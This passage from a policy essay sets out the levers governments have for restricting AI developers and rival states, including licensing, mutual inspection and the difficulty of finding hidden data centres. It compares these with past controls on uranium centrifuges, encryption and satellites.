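A government may also hesitate to punish a company it depends on. The Pentagon rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and moving a large classified system to another company can take years. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political influence and use it against restrictions. There is little evidence of hesitation so far, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government will sometimes punish a supplier it uses. But the Pentagon could turn to several other model developers, and it would probably be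 more cautious with a company that ran its data centres.

### The levers that remain

When the three main tools fail, governments have others. Most of them work best for the government of the country where the developer is based. The speeds in the table are rough judgements based partly on past cases.

| Lever | What it could stop | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract chip fabrication | New chips of a company's own design | Months | Lost sales, and a push towards rival foundries |
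| Electricity and land permits | New large data centres | Months to years | Less investment and fewer jobs |
| Finance | Expansion by companies that need outside money | Months | Less capital for harmless projects |
| Staff | Work that needs scarce experts | Days to months | Skilled people may move to rivals |
| Criminal law | Individuals and small groups within reach | Days to arrest, years to convict | Police time and more surveillance |
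| Domestic licensing | Training or internal use, before it starts | Years to pass a law, then at once | Delays for everyone who complies |
| Negotiation | A rival state's programme | Years | Concessions and intrusive inspections |
| Force | A site whose location is known | Hours | Possible war |

Huawei's history shows how long a foundry can hold a company back by refusing to make its chips. TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in September 2020 because of US rules. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, though partly because it had sold its Honor phone business. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. The refusal therefore set Huawei's phone business back about three years and gave SMIC an important customer. Google would suffer more from losing TSMC, because no other foundry could quickly replace it, but only Taiwan could easily make TSMC refuse.

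Electricity is harder for a developer to do without. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and a local authority or power company can refuse to connect a site that size. Developers can get around a slow connection by generating their own power. xAI started its Memphis data centre in 2024 partly on portable gas turbines, and the county did not issue a permit for 15 of them until July 2025. Cutting off an operating data centre would take minutes, but it would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that use it.

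Financial restrictions hurt start-ups most. In January 2025 the US Treasury began barring American investors from funding Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such restrictions have little effect on a developer that a state bank will fund, or on one that, like Google, can pay for a lot of computing from its own profits.

Restrictions on staff can work quickly. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Within about a week, equipment companies had begun withdrawing their staff. Staff sometimes act without a government order. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors.

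Criminal law is the main tool against a small group with an open-weight model, since hacking a hospital is a crime whatever software the hackers use. But police usually have to wait for a crime or a plan to commit one, and a foreign intelligence officer is unlikely ever to stand trial. If the group rents its chips, the cloud company may notice something earlier. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has tested it thoroughly against users who disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, about five out of six alarms would be false if 1% of a cloud company's jobs were AI training and the software misjudged 5% of jobs of either kind.

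Domestic licensing could be the most effective tool against a company like Google, whose staff and main data centres are within its government's reach. A developer would need permission before a large training run, so the regulator would not have to catch the developer afterwards. None of the laws in the earlier table requires this. SB 27, a Californian bill of 7 December 2026, comes closer. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would limit how much of its computing power a developer could use for AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. He supports the bill and expects it to slow progress seriously. Developers would have a reason to move work to other states or countries, and California could not impose the rule on China.

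Domestic enforcement tools don't work on a rival state, which leaves negotiation and force. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, thinks a credible threat of force might be necessary in extreme cases. A strike can destroy a data centre but not copies of the model stored elsewhere. A strike on a country with nuclear weapons could also cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably carry out their threats, but those leaders would presumably worry about nuclear war too.

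### Inspection between rivals

Two rival states that both supply themselves may have little to threaten each other with, but each still wants the other to limit what it builds. If the United States and China each fear what the other might build, each could accept a limit and inspections in return for the other doing the same. A state that broke the agreement would then lose its rival's restraint, which it cannot supply itself. Making better chips at home would not reduce the value of that restraint in the way it reduces the value of imports.

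Suppose secretly breaking the limit would be worth $80 billion to a state, but the state values its rival's restraint at $200 billion and would lose it if caught. With no fine, the state complies if the chance of detection is above 40%. It would not be deterred if the secret model would give it such a large advantage that it no longer cared what its rival did.

Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections between enemies, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that leaders would accept anything similar for AI today, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. If a state did not trust the software that monitored its rival's chips, the rival could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. This method is reliable,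 but it also stops the chips from doing permitted work.

### Secret sites

The most serious objection is that inspectors can only visit sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden sites. They expect the third to fail first as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

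Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary as the site gets smaller. The training times below assume the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 1 month |
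| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Cooling towers, unusual for a building that size | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 80 years |

One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the detection threshold of about 10,000 H100s comes from this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Still, a site just below the threshold could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations in a few days. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much harder to break in secret, because a site that size would have to stay hidden for most of a year.

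Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put 100,000 H100s' worth of chips under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Underground sites would be easier to maintain than undersea ones. Reactors like those on some aircraft carriers could power a site of that size.

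The hidden site would also need chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million, enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each. This untraced stock would stop growing if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, but they would have to monitor SMIC as closely as TSMC.

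Supporters of mutual inspection reply that it doesn't have to rely on a single method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images with suppliers' records, surprise visits and public information such as social media posts. If four independent methods each have a 30% chance of finding a site, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

or 76%, well above the 40% in the earlier example. The methods are not fully independent, however. An old mine under a working factory might defeat satellites and power monitoring together. Spies and whistleblowers are harder to defeat in this way, because somebody has to build the site, repair the chips and train the model.

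Military bases are the hardest places to check, because a state can keep inspectors out for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Its rivals can study a base's power lines and cooling from above and compare chipmakers' records with deliveries. But neither method would reliably reveal an extra 10 megawatts of AI computing at a base that already uses tens of megawatts for other work.

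## What earlier controls on nuclear, encryption and satellite technology achieved

Governments have tried before to withhold technologies from countries and companies that could build their own. Three well-documented cases are uranium centrifuges, encryption software in the 1990s and commercial satellites after 1999. They differed in how many suppliers each had, how hard each was to copy and how easily outsiders could see someone making it.

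| Item | Suppliers | Difficulty of copying | Visibility of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic centrifuge | A few industrial countries at first, about 20 countries in the end | A small engineering team needs one to three years | Very low |
| Encryption software | Hundreds of companies in dozens of countries | Anyone can copy the file, and a few programmers can write a new version | None |
| Communications satellite | A handful of companies, mostly American and European | A large, specialised industry needs many years | High, because launches are public |

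### Centrifuges and the suppliers' controls

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One machine raises it only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through many in turn. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

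Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of equipment they will sell only on certain conditions.

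Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that nearly any country can now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that he studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. His chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) reports that 14 of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges developed a machine good enough for weapons without foreign assistance. Where the dates are known, programmes working without such assistance took 25 months on average. The British and American teams of 1960 had no more than 15 technical staff each and took about 15 months. The British ran their first centrifuges on hi-fi amplifiers, because the job did not require the specialised power supplies that export rules now cover.

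By Kemp's estimate, about 5,000 of these machines could produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. A German company offered a similar centrifuge around 1960 for the equivalent of $1,800 in 2012 money, so the machines would cost about

5,000 × $1,800 = $9 million

That is the price of 180 advanced AI chips at $50,000 each, although the building, pipes and control systems would probably cost more than the centrifuges.

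The 14 countries did not work entirely independently. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, helped to develop the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner after the Second World War and later rebuilt it in Virginia. The US government released his reports between 1958 and 1960, and almost all later programmes started from them. It then reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep further research secret. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a declassified study by a US contractor, which concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small secret plant, but would need foreign help to do it quickly.

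Kemp's count also covers only countries that succeeded, so it gives no failure rate. Several of them, such as Sweden and Japan, were rich industrial countries that could have managed most engineering projects.

### How much the controls delayed nuclear programmes

Other researchers think foreign supplies mattered more. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* states that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Iraq's programme floundered until German engineers helped it, according to Physics Today's *The Gas Centrifuge and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

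Kemp doubts that most black-market help was worth much, though he accepts that the Germans helped Iraq. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from the Netherlands for Pakistan and later sold them to other countries. The drawings were incomplete and showed an advanced machine that was very hard to build, and Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have progressed faster with a simple design of its own. Blocking imports could still set back a government that had chosen to depend on them. Kemp reports that other countries learned of the Pakistani and Iranian programmes early and used that knowledge to obstruct purchases and cause delays.

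Enriching uranium is also only part of making a bomb. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans examined 17 projects with a clear political commitment to building one. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects have succeeded, and those took about 17 years, even though the technology had become easier to get.

Hymans blames those extra ten years on political leaders who interfered with their scientists. He does not credit export controls and inspections, because both were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had started well before then. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s without producing any highly enriched uranium. Three successes are too few for a reliable average, but Hymans's argument about timing is a good one. Both causes can also act together, and MIT News quotes Kemp as saying that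 technology barriers can make a badly run programme's problems worse.

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) gives suppliers more credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It argues that fewer countries get what they need when suppliers form a cartel than when they compete, because competition lets a buyer play one supplier off against another. The paper uses this to explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons instead of the 25 or more that some analysts predicted. However, many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, so the controls cannot account for the whole difference.

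The controls also helped governments discover weapons programmes. A government that bought parts abroad had to deal with people whom intelligence agencies could watch, and surveillance of Khan exposed some of his customers. Programmes that bought nothing from such networks could stay hidden far longer. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it 34 years later. In the compliance condition, self-supply reduced p as well as A.

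### Iraq and the reform of inspections

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked that no nuclear material was missing from the sites a country had declared, but they did not look for undeclared sites. Iraq passed these inspections while it built a secret programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors were visiting.

Newspapers had reported that Iraq was smuggling nuclear equipment, and Saddam Hussein had spoken publicly of his nuclear ambitions. But according to Pursuit's *Fixing the Blind Spot in Nuclear Inspections*, the inspectors were not allowed to use press reports and had to rely on declarations and their own visits.

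The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. They found that Iraq had tried several ways of enriching uranium, including one that used large electromagnets. The United States had abandoned that method after the Second World War and then largely declassified it. Suppliers had paid little attention to it because they thought it was obsolete.

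The IAEA then began to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. It used satellite images, intelligence and press reports, and its inspectors took dust samples, which can contain particles of enriched uranium long after enrichment has stopped. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By early 2021 the protocol was in force in 136 countries, according to FDD. It is voluntary, though. Iran had applied it under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021.

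Inspections can be very thorough when a government wants them to succeed. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them, according to Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections there and in Iraq and Libya. Libya was less forthcoming, and its centrifuge programme went undetected for about 16 years.

### Encryption and the limits on key length

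Encryption scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of bits (binary digits). Someone without the key may have to try every possible key to read the message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The United States limited the length of keys in exported products so that its intelligence agencies could still break the encryption.

US export rules originally treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, which needed a State Department licence. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could then export software with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan to develop products with key recovery, a feature that lets the authorities obtain the key.

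In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed how weak these limits were by building a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Foreign buyers who found American products too weak could buy stronger encryption from other countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used methods stronger than the 56-bit standard. Supporters of the controls replied that American products were better. A Commerce Department report, quoted by the Cato Institute, which opposed the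 controls, reached the same conclusion, but relied on a classified survey of only 28 products. Hoffman and colleagues found that foreign and American products were of comparable quality on average.

Most people used whatever encryption came with their web browser, even when stronger products were available. For years, export controls limited the export versions of the main American browsers to 40-bit keys. The controls therefore weakened the security of ordinary foreign users, while criminals and foreign governments that wanted strong encryption could download it free.

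Software was also very hard to contain. The rules defined exports broadly enough to include giving software to a foreign embassy inside the United States (Denning and Baugh, 1999, *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*). But after Netscape removed the encryption from its browser's source code to comply with the rules and published the code in March 1998, programmers based mainly in Australia put strong encryption back within about a day. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) discusses how the rules made it harder for American developers to take part in this kind of open-source work.

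By 1999 the government was under pressure from several directions. Software companies were losing sales, and online shops and banks needed secure connections. Committees in both houses of Congress had approved bills to loosen the controls, according to Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In May a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was a form of speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the 1999 count as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules, though it was probably one of many influences.

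Rules issued in January 2000 let American companies export strong encryption to most customers. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, received reports after export and could examine sales to foreign governments and armed forces. It had largely stopped denying exports, but it could still learn what companies were selling.

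The old limits on encryption continued to weaken security years later. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites, including some of the US government's own, to use the weak "export-grade" encryption that their software still supported.

### Satellites and the market for foreign parts

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap* recounts that engineers from Loral, the satellite's manufacturer, became involved in the aftermath. Congress feared that American advice on the failure would help China build better missiles. In 1998 it passed a law, effective March 1999, that put all satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons.

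ITAR also applied to American parts inside foreign products. A French company that used one controlled American component in a satellite needed US permission to export the whole satellite, and in practice could not launch it from China. European manufacturers responded by designing "ITAR-free" satellites. *The First Barrier*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes one that the satellite operator Eutelsat ordered without any US components so that it could use a Chinese rocket. China's bid for the launch was as much as 40% below those of Western competitors.

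American satellite manufacturers lost a lot of market share, but estimates of the loss vary widely. The Space Review puts their average share at 83% before the change and 50% afterwards. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites a fall from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Breaking Defense gives a fall from about 70% to below 30% by 2008. These figures cover different years and may not count the same satellites.

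The industry blamed the rules. Its trade association estimated that American companies lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009, but it was also campaigning to change the law. Via Satellite (2000) said it might be impossible to tell how much of the decline the controls had caused. World revenue from making satellites had fallen from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. European manufacturers were also becoming more competitive, and might have gained some of the market anyway.

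Chinese buyers provide the clearest evidence. The Space Review reports that after the change no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to US export rules, and that they chose European ones instead. But China was too small a part of the world market for this alone to explain a fall of 20 points or more. The rest of the fall depends on how much delays and paperwork deterred other customers, which is much harder to measure.

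Europe could assemble a satellite without American companies, but it had trouble replacing every small American component. In 2013 Thales Alenia Space, the main seller of satellites advertised as ITAR-free, acknowledged that some contained controlled American electronics and said its suppliers had misinformed it.

The controls kept American satellites off Chinese rockets but did not stop China from buying satellites or improving its launchers. Nobody knows how much faster its rockets would have improved with American advice. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department licensing in 2014. By then some customers had chosen other suppliers, and an analyst had warned in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that lifting the rules might not bring them back.

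### Which AI inputs resemble these cases

| AI input | Closest earlier case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | High-performance centrifuges | Only one company makes them |
| AI chips | Basic centrifuges and satellites | Other countries with advanced suppliers apply similar controls |
| Large data centres | Nuclear reactors | They leave no radioactive traces |
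| Model weights | Encryption software | Nobody can rewrite them cheaply from a description |
| Training methods | Zippe's reports | They are of little use without chips |

Lithography machines are the best candidates for lasting control because they are far harder to build than any centrifuge, and export controls can be useful even against centrifuges. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that even Kemp considered them useful against high-performance models.

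How well the comparison between chips and centrifuges holds depends on what the buyer wants. A bomb needs a fixed amount of enriched uranium, so a country with slow centrifuges can build more of them or wait longer. A government that wants one particular AI model can do much the same with slower chips, but a company that has to keep up with its competitors cannot. Chips are also far harder to make than basic centrifuges, as China's difficulties with yield and memory show.

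US satellite controls show the risk of restricting exports when other suppliers do not. European companies could sell China comparable satellites, and their governments let them. By contrast, no company outside the reach of the US chip controls yet sells a comparable AI chip in large numbers, and Japan and the Netherlands also restrict chipmaking equipment. If those two countries stopped, their companies could replace American toolmakers in China, much as European companies replaced American satellite makers. American chipmakers also have a very large home market, so losing Chinese customers threatens them less than losing foreign customers threatened satellite makers.

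Encryption is the nearest parallel for model weights, because both are files that anyone can copy and send abroad. After a developer publishes its weights, controls on them are likely to do about as little as the limits on encryption did. Controls on unpublished weights could achieve more, provided the developer also prevents theft. A few programmers could write strong encryption from a published description, but a rival would have to train its own frontier model at great expense. Such controls might face a legal challenge in the United States, as the encryption rules did, because it remains unsettled there whether publishing weights is protected speech.

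AI inspectors would face the same problem of undeclared sites that the IAEA faced in Iraq, but without some of the IAEA's methods. Small data centres are as easy to hide as centrifuge plants, although very large ones are about as conspicuous as reactors. Nuclear inspectors can detect enrichment from dust years later, but a finished training run leaves no such residue, so AI inspectors who arrive late would have to rely on records, witnesses and whatever is still on the machines.

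Purchases of foreign chips can reveal an AI programme, as dealings with A.Q. Khan revealed nuclear programmes, but a developer that buys only domestic chips makes no foreign purchases to detect.
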